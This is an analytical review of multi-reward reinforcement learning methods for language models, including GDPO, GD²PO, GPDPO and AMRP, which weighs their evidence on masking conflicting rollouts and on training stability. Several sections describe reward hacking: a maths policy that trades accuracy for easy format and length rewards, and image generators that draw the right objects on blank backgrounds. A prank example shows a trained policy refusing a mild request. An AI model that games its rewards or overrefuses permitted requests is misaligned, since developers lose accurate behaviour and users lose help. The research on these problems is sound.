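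If this is right, masking mostly affects the early part of tool-calling training, after which GD²PO becomes nearly the same as GDPO. In the experiment with the two halves, the small loss from training on the "most conflicted" half of a group would also be weaker evidence of how useful conflicting rollouts are, because late in training that half may contain no conflicts.

The rate was generally higher with eight rollouts per prompt than with four. *GD²PO* attributes this to the greater variety of comparisons in a larger group. But with normally distributed scores, group size alone wouldn't change the rate, because subtracting the group mean doesn't affect the correlation between two rewards. The difference may therefore come from the shape of the score distributions, or from differences in what the two policies learned.

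### Is training steadier?

*GD²PO* describes its method as stabilising the optimisation of both objectives. Its evidence is a set of curves for Qwen2.5-7B, in which both scores rise together and stay above the baselines for most of training. The curves are a sign of faster learning but little evidence of stability, because they don't show how much repeated runs differ. Training also ended after 100 steps, about one pass through the prompts, which may be too early for a collapse to appear.

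The tool-calling experiments are more informative because they have five runs per method. Across the six combinations of model and rewards, the root-mean-square standard deviation was 4.0 points for GRPO, 3.4 for GDPO, 3.2 for the hard rule and 3.0 for the soft rule. Results varied less with the hard rule than with GDPO in four of the six combinations, and less with the soft rule than with GDPO in three. With five runs each, one standard deviation would have to be about three times the other to rule out chance in a single comparison. Masking may make training slightly more repeatable, but an effect this small could easily be due to chance.

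The evidence that GDPO prevents a late decline is stronger. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO, correctness started to fall after about 400 of 500 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness kept improving. In tool calling, however, the number of steps needed to learn the format varied more between runs with GDPO than with GRPO. GDPO thus seems to improve one kind of stability and worsen another while keeping every rollout.

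### Trade-offs that drop out of training

Suppose a user asks how to remove bathroom mould with bleach, and the policy samples four answers. The scores are invented, and the last two columns assume equal weights.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantages | Sum | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full steps, no warnings | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.15, −0.82 | +0.33 | Masks |
| B: full steps with warnings | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.82, +0.82 | +1.64 | Keeps |
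| C: declines to help | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.15, +1.15 | 0.00 | Masks |
| D: vague and dangerous | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.82, −1.15 | −1.97 | Keeps |

Masking answers A and C does little harm here. The policy still learns to write more answers like B and fewer like D, and A and C would have had little influence under GDPO anyway.

Masking loses more when the policy can't yet write B, or when no such answer exists. If the policy samples two answers like A and two like C, the rewards conflict on every rollout and the prompt contributes nothing. At equal weights, the policy would also learn nothing from this group under GDPO. But if the developer sets the weights to 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, GDPO gives A an advantage of −0.4 and C an advantage of +0.4, before batch normalisation, and the policy learns to decline, whereas the hard rule still masks all four answers.

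The hard rule leaves the weights little influence over trade-offs, much as training on reward-consistent pairs seemed to. In every rollout it keeps, the advantages have the same sign, so the weights can change the size of their sum but not its sign. A developer who wants a more cautious model would have to change the rewards or rely on the policy generalizing from easier prompts. The soft rule can keep a rollout with conflicting advantages when the weights are very unequal. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, a rollout with advantages of +1 and −1 has $S = 0.9$, so it stays.

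Reweighting adds to the loss of training signal, because the prompts with the hardest choices are likely to have the most conflicts and so lose the most influence. An earlier method for role-playing agents, *MOA* (2025), avoids part of the problem by choosing one reward to focus on at each stage. It reduces the influence of rollouts that do well on other rewards but badly on the chosen one, and leaves rollouts with the opposite pattern alone, so the policy still learns which side to favour.

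In tool calling, the hard rule can discard good answers. If a rollout makes the right call after less reasoning than the others in its group, the rule masks it because its advantage is positive on correctness and negative on length. Xu and colleagues later found that many of the answers masked in this task were entirely correct. As long as length still varies, the policy learns from correct answers mainly when they also contain a lot of reasoning.

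*GD²PO* gives an example of a mild trade-off, in which a user asked for pranks to play on a neighbour. The GDPO policy advised keeping any prank safe and harmless but didn't suggest one. The GD²PO policy, trained with the hard rule, recommended against pranks altogether and proposed a block party instead. *GD²PO* presents this as better behaviour because it sets a clearer boundary. Someone who wanted a harmless joke might disagree, and a developer who agreed with them probably couldn't have changed this behaviour by raising the weight on usefulness.

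## GPDPO: recovering comparisons from the masked answers

*GD²PO*'s hard rule masks an answer whenever its advantages on two rewards have opposite signs. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind reward consistency) argued that this wastes useful information. Their method, GPDPO, keeps the mask and adds a second loss that compares masked answers with other answers in the same group. They used the same tool-calling task and rewards (correctness, longer reasoning and, in some runs, format).

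### The same answer, masked or kept

An advantage compares an answer with its group's average, so GD²PO may mask an answer in one group and keep it in another. Suppose an answer in a group of four makes the right tool call and scores 0.8 for length, and one of the other three answers makes a wrong call. If the others score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 for length, the average is 0.775 and both of the answer's advantages are positive. If the 0.7 were 0.9, the average would be 0.825, the answer's length advantage would be negative, and GD²PO would mask it.

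To measure this, Xu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-1.7B models that were 50 steps into GD²PO training. They then held one answer fixed, changed the others in its group, and counted how often the masking decision for that answer changed.

| Change to the group | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge from 4 to 64 answers | 16.2% | 27.1% |
| Replace the others in a group of 4 | 9.2% | 15.9% |
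| Replace the others in a group of 16 | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Replace the others in a group of 64 | 5.4% | 6.1% |

The last row is probably too low, because both sets of 63 answers came from the same pool of 128 and shared about half their members.

Enlarging the group changed more decisions than replacing the other answers in a group of four. If a larger group only made the averages less noisy, one would expect it to change fewer, so it probably also shifts decisions in one direction. This could be because four answers often tie on correctness, which rules out a conflict, while 64 rarely will. Ties may also be why *GD²PO* found more conflicts with eight answers per prompt than with four.

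Masking only partly explains this sensitivity. In the example above, changing the one length score would lower GDPO's total for the answer from 1.15 to 0, so its update would be just as sensitive without a mask. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much GDPO's totals vary.

### What the mask discards

Over two full training runs, GD²PO masked 35,937 answers with two rewards and 58,689 with three, or about 9% and 14% of all sampled answers. Of the masked answers, 23% and 27% matched the correct tool call exactly. The paper doesn't give the same figure for unmasked answers, so the masked ones may still be worse than average.

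Most masked answers also Pareto-dominated at least one other answer in their group or were dominated by one (88% with two rewards and 87% with three), with ties allowed on some rewards. About 44% of the masked answers only lost such comparisons, around 14% only won them, and around 29% did both.

Even if two rewards were unrelated and normally distributed, about 70% of masked answers in groups of four would have a clear ordering, so the high share is not very surprising. Ties add many more. In the run with two rewards, 52,421 dominance pairs included a masked answer, but one answer was better on both rewards in only 6,374 of them. In 29,229 pairs, more than half of the total, the answers tied on correctness and were ranked only by length, with longer reasoning counted as better. In the other 16,818, they tied on length and differed in correctness.

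### The pairwise loss

GPDPO collects every pair in which one answer dominates the other and at least one of the two is masked. For each answer $y$ it computes

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the answers. This is the average change in the log-probability of the answer's tokens since the step began. With $y_w$ as the dominating answer and $y_l$ as the dominated one, the full loss is

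$$L = L_{\text{GD²PO}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average over pairs of } \Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.1. The second term resembles DPO, but its reference is the policy at the start of the current step instead of the original model. This term changes only the probabilities of masked answers. If a pair includes an unmasked answer, the term treats that answer's probability as fixed, since the main loss already trains on it.

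Here is an invented group of four, with correctness on the paper's scale from −3 to 3 and length from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Advantages | GDPO total | Hard rule | Dominates | Net pushes from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.6 | +1.34, −0.11 | +1.23 | Masks | C, D | 2 up |
| B | −1 | 1.0 | −0.45, +1.65 | +1.20 | Masks | D | 1 up |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | +0.45, −0.55 | −0.10 | Masks | D | 0 |
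| D | −3 | 0.4 | −1.34, −0.99 | −2.33 | Keeps | None | None |

GD²PO masks A, which makes the correct call, because its length score is 0.025 below average. It also masks B and C, so the policy learns only from D. GPDPO adds four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over D and C over D. At the start of the step every $u$ is 0, so each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, and pushes its winner up and its loser down equally hard, whatever the size of the reward gap. C wins one pair and loses one, so its pushes cancel.

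A and B stay unordered because each is better on one reward. GPDPO still makes B more likely, even though B's tool call is mostly wrong, because D is even worse. The same could happen with helpfulness and safety. In the bathroom mould example, GPDPO would make the masked answer without warnings more likely because it beats the vague and dangerous answer on both rewards. The answer with warnings is slightly less helpful, so it doesn't dominate the one without. Xu and colleagues tested only tool calling, so it is unclear how often this would matter.

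GPDPO still relies on the sensitive masking decision. Whether A dominates D depends only on those two answers, but the mask determines if the pair enters the loss, and the mask depends on the rest of the group.

With the published settings, the added term is weak. The two-reward run had about 262 such pairs per step, and the loss divides by their number, so each pair's weight on an answer is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 / 262$, or about 0.00002. An unmasked answer of average length with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 1/512, or about 0.002, which is about 100 times as large. Unless the code scales the terms differently, this loss is unlikely to change the policy much.

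### Results on API-Bank

The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls on API-Bank's 597 questions.

| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, length | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.47 | 60.97 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 64.82 | 65.49 | 64.66 | 66.00 |
| Correctness, format, length | Qwen3-1.7B | 59.80 | 61.14 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 64.15 | 62.31 | 63.32 | 65.33 |

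GPDPO ranked first in all four comparisons, leading GD²PO by 15, 8, 5 and 12 questions. Xu and colleagues highlight a gain of 6.1 points, or eight questions, on the hardest level with the smaller model and two rewards. With three rewards, the same model answered two fewer questions correctly on that level with GPDPO than with GD²PO.

Every figure comes from one evaluation of a single run, which the paper calls "selected" without explaining how it was chosen. When *GD²PO* repeated its hard rule five times on this benchmark with other models, the standard deviations were between 1.4 and 5.0 points. If these results had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs would have one of 2.8 points, which is larger than any of GPDPO's gains over GD²PO. However, GPDPO came first in all four rows, which would happen only once in 256 times if the four methods were equally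 good and the runs weren't selected for their results. This is some evidence for GPDPO, though how the runs were selected could easily undermine it.

### A second test of masking

The same table compares GD²PO with GRPO and GDPO, which mask nothing. With the 1.7B model, GD²PO beat both methods under both reward sets. With the 4B model and two rewards, it scored one question below GRPO and five below GDPO. With three rewards, it scored six questions above GDPO but five below GRPO. Its average lead over GDPO across the four rows is 0.8 points, well within the likely variation between single runs. These results neither confirm nor rule out the gains reported in *GD²PO*.

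Masking did worse on a task with less closely related rewards. In *AnchorCredit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to use pictures and text to predict a product's packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it can be folded. They also trained it to estimate the fat, carbohydrate and protein in photographed meals. Each quantity had its own reward, and the policy sampled eight answers per prompt. Lower is better for the errors below, and higher is better for F1, which measures accuracy on the foldability question.

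| Method | Weight error | Dimensions error | Folding F1 | Nutrition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9% | 22.5% | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| GDPO | 26.2% | 20.5% | 88.3% | 38.7% |
| GD²PO, adapted | 27.4% | 21.7% | 78.2% | 39.7% |

GD²PO was worse than GDPO on all four measures, but most of the gaps are small and each method again had only one training run. When Li and colleagues trained GRPO three times, its average weight error was 28.4%, 2.5 points below the figure in the table, so the gap of about one point between GDPO and GD²PO on weight is weak evidence of a difference. The ten-point drop on folding is harder to dismiss, because GRPO's three-run average on that measure differed from the table's figure by only half a point.

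The mask may have caused the drop, because it discards answers that are right about folding but slightly worse than average on weight. The policy can get both weight and folding right, so the two don't really compete. Li and colleagues' own method applies each reward's advantage to the sentences and output values that concern it, so an error about weight doesn't have to penalise correct reasoning about folding. Adding this method to GDPO raised folding F1 to 91.9% and lowered both product errors.

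### Ordering pairs by dominance or by total

Xu and colleagues tested variants of GPDPO on the 1.7B model with two rewards:

| Version | Correct calls |
|---|---|
| GD²PO, no added loss | 62.48% |
| Pairs ordered by summed reward | 61.81% |
| Reference fixed at the initial policy | 62.81% |
| Only pairs where the winner is better on both rewards | 63.48% |
| Dominance changes the advantages instead of adding a loss | 63.82% |
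| Full GPDPO | 64.99% |

They conclude from the second row that the gain comes from pairs on which the rewards agree. If extra pairs were useful in themselves, ordering them by summed reward should also have helped, but the result fell below GD²PO.

The result is only four questions below GD²PO. Correctness has a range of six points and length only one, so if the variant adds the raw rewards, the total mostly follows correctness. In the invented group, it would add the comparisons A over B and C over B, both of which favour the better tool call. One would expect these comparisons to raise the share of correct calls, so the lower result is odd, and chance may be the better explanation.

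Chance could explain the other differences too. Xu and colleagues also tried $\lambda$ at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2, which gave 63.82%, 64.66% and 63.15%. The standard deviation across these three runs and the six in the table is 1.0 points, no more than one would expect from nine runs of the same method. This is consistent with the calculation that the added loss is very weak.

### Dominance as the main training signal

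Other methods use dominance for much more of the training signal. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) sort each group into ranks. Undominated answers form the first rank, answers dominated only by those form the second, and so on. Answers in a better rank always get a higher advantage, and the developer's weights only adjust advantages within a rank. In the invented group, A and B would share the first rank, C would be second and D third. If the weights favoured correctness, A would get a higher advantage than B. The weights can therefore settle a trade-off between aspects, which GPDPO's pairs leave open.

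Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, go further and train on dominance alone, mostly with tests or written constraints that an answer passes or fails. Their method, POLPO, raises the total probability of all complete rankings of a group of answers that respect every dominance relation. For example, if A dominates C and nothing is known about B, B may come anywhere in the ranking.

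They compared this with a version that orders answers by the share of tests passed, using three seeds for each. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the dominance version solved 44.7% of problems with a 0.6B model, and the share-based version solved 42.0%. With a 4B model, the figures were 67.9% and 67.4%. Both differences favour dominance, but neither is conclusive given the spread between seeds.

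A small experiment shows more clearly how a policy can earn a high total reward while almost always failing one test. The policy had to build a program that prints one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a combined word for multiples of both. Each number from 1 to 60 had its own test, and 33 is the only multiple of both in that range. After about 150,000 sampled programs, GRPO trained on the share of tests passed was passing 98% of the tests on average, but it passed the test for 33 only 0.03% of the time, compared with 99% for POLPO.

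Yamashita and colleagues also applied the ordinary DPO loss to all dominance pairs, which is close to using GPDPO's added loss alone. On MBPP, this method passed no larger a share of tests than GRPO. On prompts with one to five checkable constraints, however, it satisfied all of them 61.0% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GRPO and 56.8% for GDPO. The lead over GDPO is large compared with the spread between seeds (0.6 and 0.3 points), so dominance pairs can be a useful signal when they carry more weight than in GPDPO.

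Dominance suits these tasks because one answer can usually pass every test, so an answer that dominates another is a step towards a full solution. When the rewards really compete, a full solution may not exist, and if no answer in a group dominates another, POLPO gets no training signal from that group. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### What the training curves show

Xu and colleagues present GPDPO as a fix for unstable training, and support this with curves for the 1.7B model with three rewards. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 200 steps. Entropy measures how varied the policy's token choices are, and a sharp fall can indicate collapse.

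| Method | Correctness reward | Format reward | Length reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD²PO | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.072 |
| GPDPO | 1.63 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.080 |

GRPO had a correctness reward of 1.42 and an entropy of 0.075. GPDPO therefore reached higher rewards without losing entropy faster, but none of the three runs collapsed, so the curves don't show that GPDPO prevents collapse. Each method was run only once, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The curves also don't predict test results well. GD²PO got 16 more questions right than GRPO on API-Bank, although its correctness reward was slightly lower.

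The paper also tracks the share of conflicting answers and the share of pairs in which neither answer dominates, excluding complete ties. Both shares fell faster and ended lower with GPDPO than with the other three methods. But conflicts also disappear when answers tie at the maximum score, and GPDPO's format and length rewards were closer to their maximum of 1 than GD²PO's. The lower conflict rates may therefore mean only that the policy had learned these two easy rewards sooner, which is plausible because so many of the pairs in GPDPO's loss concern length.

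## Training stability when a reward is added, changed or removed

Most tests of discarding and masking compare final scores and provide little evidence about stability. Other researchers have changed one reward slightly, replaced a weak reward model with a stronger one, or added a reward, and observed the effect on training. Their results suggest that rewards can destabilise training for reasons largely unrelated to conflict.

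### Why a small change in reward can flip the policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a slight change in the reward can cause a large change in the best policy. The value of each action changes at most in proportion to the change in reward, but the best policy depends only on which action has the highest value. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best choice, so a policy that always takes the best action can switch completely from one to the other. A policy that divides its choices evenly among $m$ tied actions would move $(m-1)/m$ of its probability to the single best action, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

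The short, correct answer and the full answer with a false claim both total 0.60 at equal weights. With weights of 0.51 on factuality and 0.49 on completeness, the short answer totals 0.606 and the full one 0.596, so the best policy always writes the short answer. If the developer swaps the two weights, the totals become 0.594 and 0.604, and the best policy always writes the full answer.

Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, removes the jump. With a bonus of strength $\alpha$, the best policy picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, swapping the weights lowers the probability of the short answer from 52.5% to 47.5%. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the probability falls from almost 100% to almost 0%, which in practice is still a jump. The usual KL penalty has a similar smoothing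 effect, which is also weak when the penalty is small.

The theorem concerns ties, and conflict is only one source of them. If the reward checks only the final answer to a maths problem, all correct solutions tie, and a second reward can decide between them. In one of Xu's examples, a maths model lost 0.0003 of reward for every token by which it missed a requested length. It learned to control the length of its output without becoming less accurate.

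Discarding an aspect can therefore remove a tie or create one. Discarding completeness leaves the short answer above ahead by 0.9 to 0.4, a lead that no small change would reverse. But discarding the length penalty would make all the correct maths solutions tie again. The theory gives no general reason to discard a conflicting aspect.

### Three versions of a 72B model

Xu tested this sensitivity on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles images and text. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general requests, and each kind had its own reward model. The three trained models differed as follows:

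| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original three | All |
| 2 | Slightly modified safety model, other two unchanged | All |
| 3 | Original three | All except about 200 ambiguous ones |

Human annotators found the 200 prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal, so helpfulness and safety may well conflict on them. On safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data, Models 2 and 3 performed quite differently from Model 1. Xu concludes that the final policy is extremely sensitive to its reward models and data.

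This experiment measures stability as insensitivity to small changes, but it has no clear baseline. Xu doesn't say how much the safety model changed and mentions no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Training in a second software framework gave similar curves and final performance, which suggests that chance variation was modest. But a large difference between two models doesn't prove that the policy jumped. Showing a jump would require making the reward change smaller and smaller and finding that the effect didn't shrink with it.

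The training settings may also have made the policy unusually sensitive. The KL coefficient was only 0.001. Advantages were calculated relative to the group, as in GRPO, so a tiny difference in reward could produce large advantages when the rollouts otherwise tied.

Model 3 gives the most direct evidence on discarding conflicting examples. Leaving out 200 prompts, fewer than two batches of 128, apparently changed how the policy behaved on other prompts. If the effect is real, discarding even a few conflicting examples can change what the policy learns. But Xu didn't try removing 200 random prompts, so the change may not have been due to the conflict. Each prompt also had only one reward model, so no answer received two rewards.

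A fourth model, trained with the modified safety reward and without the 200 prompts, would have tested whether discarding them improves stability. If it had differed less from Model 3 than Model 2 did from Model 1, removing the prompts would have made the policy less sensitive to the reward. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

### Collapse with a single reward model

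Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models in stages. The RLHF stage used one overall score from one reward model, apart from a penalty for mixing languages. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, training tended to collapse, and three techniques helped to delay this:

- They used the usual KL penalty.
- A sequence-level loss averaged over the tokens in each answer first, so that long answers didn't count for more than short ones.
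- Reward shaping standardised the scores within each group and squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −0.79, −0.49, 0 and 0.92.

The table shows the step at which each run produced its best model before any collapse. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and the last column gives the ArenaHard score corrected for style, including length.

| Policy | Reward model | Techniques | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled |
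|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| 7B | 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| 7B | 7B | All three | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |
| 8B | 72B | All three | 500 | 90.03 | 89.11 |
| 8B | 72B | None | 600 | 91.04 | 89.37 |

With the small reward model, the techniques extended useful training from 350 to 950 steps. With the large one, training was stable without them and the scores were slightly higher. But longer training didn't always produce a better policy. Reward shaping added 400 steps and two points on ArenaHard, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8, so the extra training may have mostly improved style.

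The two halves of the table use different policies, so the table alone can't show that the reward model made the difference. A separate experiment is more helpful because it trained the same 7B policy with reward models of several sizes. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7B reward model, but answer length stayed much steadier with the 72B one, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition was about three points higher. The 72B reward model also had a lower error rate on RewardBench, at 4.9% compared with 8.0%. Wang and colleagues also found that training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike the reward model's training data.

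Stability here means avoiding collapse. Disagreement between aspects can't explain the collapses, because there was only one quality score. The more likely cause is that the policy found answers that the reward model scored wrongly. An inaccurate aspect reward will often conflict with the others as a result of its errors, so a developer who dropped it might see steadier training and blame the conflict. A better reward model for that aspect would have solved the problem without losing the aspect.

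In the NVIDIA models, general quality also conflicted with strict instructions. After RLHF, an 8B model's score on IFEval fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an overlap between the training and test prompts, but also to a reward model that favoured qualities at odds with the strict constraints. In the next stage, a program checked whether answers met the constraints. Using that check alone made answers worse in other ways, since a bad summary can still meet a 300-word limit.

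Wang and colleagues kept both rewards. An answer that breaks a constraint gets 0, and any other answer gets $1 + \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its quality score standardised within the group. An acceptable answer one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.73, and one standard deviation below gets 1.27. This reverses ALaRM's order, in which the overall score had to pass a threshold before the narrower reward counted. The IFEval score rose to 83.3%, while the ArenaHard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3. They report no collapse in this stage, though they attribute much of its stability to leaving out prompts on which every rollout got the same reward.

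### Adding a reward to delay reward hacking

A policy hacks a reward when it earns a higher score without doing what the developer wanted. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports this in image generators trained only on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. The generators often drew the right objects on a plain or missing background.

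Adding HPS, a model's estimate of which images people prefer, gave richer scenes that still had the right objects. Reward hacking became milder and started later, but it could still dominate if training went on long enough, so the paper recommends stopping early. A KL penalty helped less. It slowed training, but at similar rewards the images had much the same faults as those from a run without it.

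Discarding a reward just because it conflicts with another can remove a useful penalty. An image with the right objects and a blank background would tend to have a positive advantage on GenEval and a negative one on HPS. Adding the two rewards together makes the policy less likely to produce such images. GD²PO's hard rule would mask them, so the policy would get no direct penalty for the blank background.

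The evidence consists of example images, with no count of how often hacking occurred. Liang and colleagues compared results at equal GenEval scores when testing the KL penalty, but they describe no such comparison for the second reward, so it may have delayed hacking partly by slowing progress on the first. In their main experiments, the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.976 when trained on the GenEval reward alone and 0.924 when trained on three rewards for the same number of steps.

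In these experiments, DDPO, an older reinforcement learning method for image generators, diverged when it trained this model on GenEval, HPS and CLIP (a score for how well the image matches the prompt) together. The combination of DDPO with GenEval, whose scores are sparse and all-or-nothing, is a more likely cause than disagreement between the rewards. DDPO also diverged on GenEval alone but not on HPS or CLIP alone, and both GRPO and the paper's own method made steady progress on all three together.

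Liang and colleagues' method, like PPO, uses a value model to predict rewards. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving the value model a separate output for each reward raised the GenEval score from 0.424 with one shared output to 0.499, and the other two scores also rose. The rewards had been interfering with one another inside the value model, and separate outputs reduced this interference without dropping any reward.

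### How easy rewards crowd out a hard one

Reward hacking usually exploits a fault in a reward, but Yuan and colleagues describe a kind that can happen even if every reward is sound, because the policy exploits the way the rewards are added together. In their maths experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The answers had also become much shorter.

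Suppose an answer earns one point each for being correct, short and well formatted, and the policy samples eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are short, well formatted and wrong, so each earns 2. The eighth is correct but too long and badly formatted, so it earns 1. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so training makes the only correct answer less likely. Once correct answers stop appearing, every answer in a group gets the same accuracy reward, and the policy can't learn from that reward.

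The rewards conflict in this group, but a short, correct and well-formatted answer would satisfy all three. Standardising each reward separately doesn't help, since the correct answer still gains 2.65 from one reward and loses 2.65 from each of the other two. GD²PO's hard rule would mask all eight answers, which prevents a harmful update but also discards the only correct answer.

A higher weight on accuracy can fix the problem if it exceeds the other two weights combined. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, at which the two kinds of answer in this example tie exactly. Their own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), resets the weights during training:

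$$w_i \;\propto\; \log\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)\,\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the recent average of reward $i$, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose all three rewards are pass-or-fail, accuracy averages 0.2, the other two average 0.9, and none is changing. With the weights scaled to average 1, accuracy gets 2.73 and the others get 0.14 each. The correct answer in the example then scores 2.73 and the wrong ones score 0.27. AMRP gives the easy rewards very little weight while accuracy lags, and restores their weight as accuracy catches up.

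The table gives average scores over three maths benchmarks.

| Training | Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.92% | 25.58% | 56.42% |
| GRPO | Equal | 37.53% | 94.36% | 94.18% |
| GRPO | Fixed, favouring accuracy | 45.92% | 97.17% | 97.06% |
| GRPO | AMRP | 60.72% | 70.19% | 69.34% |
| GDPO | Equal | 52.54% | 86.20% | 85.83% |
| GDPO | AMRP | 57.24% | 66.38% | 65.79% |
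| PPO | Equal | 54.34% | 53.47% | 55.76% |
| PPO | AMRP | 57.79% | 49.33% | 59.42% |

With GRPO, AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights but only about five over the untrained model, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the damage done by equal weights. It also lowered the format and length scores by about 24 points each. That tradeoff is good for someone who mainly wants correct answers, but it changes what the policy optimises. On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6% with almost no loss on the other two rewards. The comparison has no run trained on accuracy alone, so it does not show whether a developer could have dropped the format and length rewards.

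This experiment measures stability within a run, where accuracy fell while the total reward kept rising. The results don't include the spread across seeds. Yuan and colleagues' other AMRP settings reached accuracies between 54.5% and 60.7%. Every setting beat equal weights, but the worst ended slightly below the untrained model.

The idea of changing the weights during training is older. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first posted in October 2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues pointed out that reward models that each capture a different aspect of quality are hard to weight. They also assumed that each model is a useful guide only up to a certain score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that one way to find that score is to train a policy on the reward model without a KL penalty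 and see where the ratings from a more trusted "gold" model stop rising.

These scores become targets, which the policy must meet while staying as close as possible to the original model. Each reward's weight is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the reward is below its target and falls once it is above. In the maths example, the format reward would lose its influence after reaching its target, even if it were easy to raise further. Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each reward within its useful range improved evaluation results. The method addresses the overuse of individual rewards, which can happen whether or not the rewards conflict.

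Neither approach resolves a real trade-off between rewards, and Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards to future work. If safety can rise only when helpfulness falls, AMRP will tend to favour whichever has the lower average score, even if the developer cares more about the other. Constraints let the developer choose the targets, but if no policy can meet them all, the multipliers on the unmet targets will keep growing.
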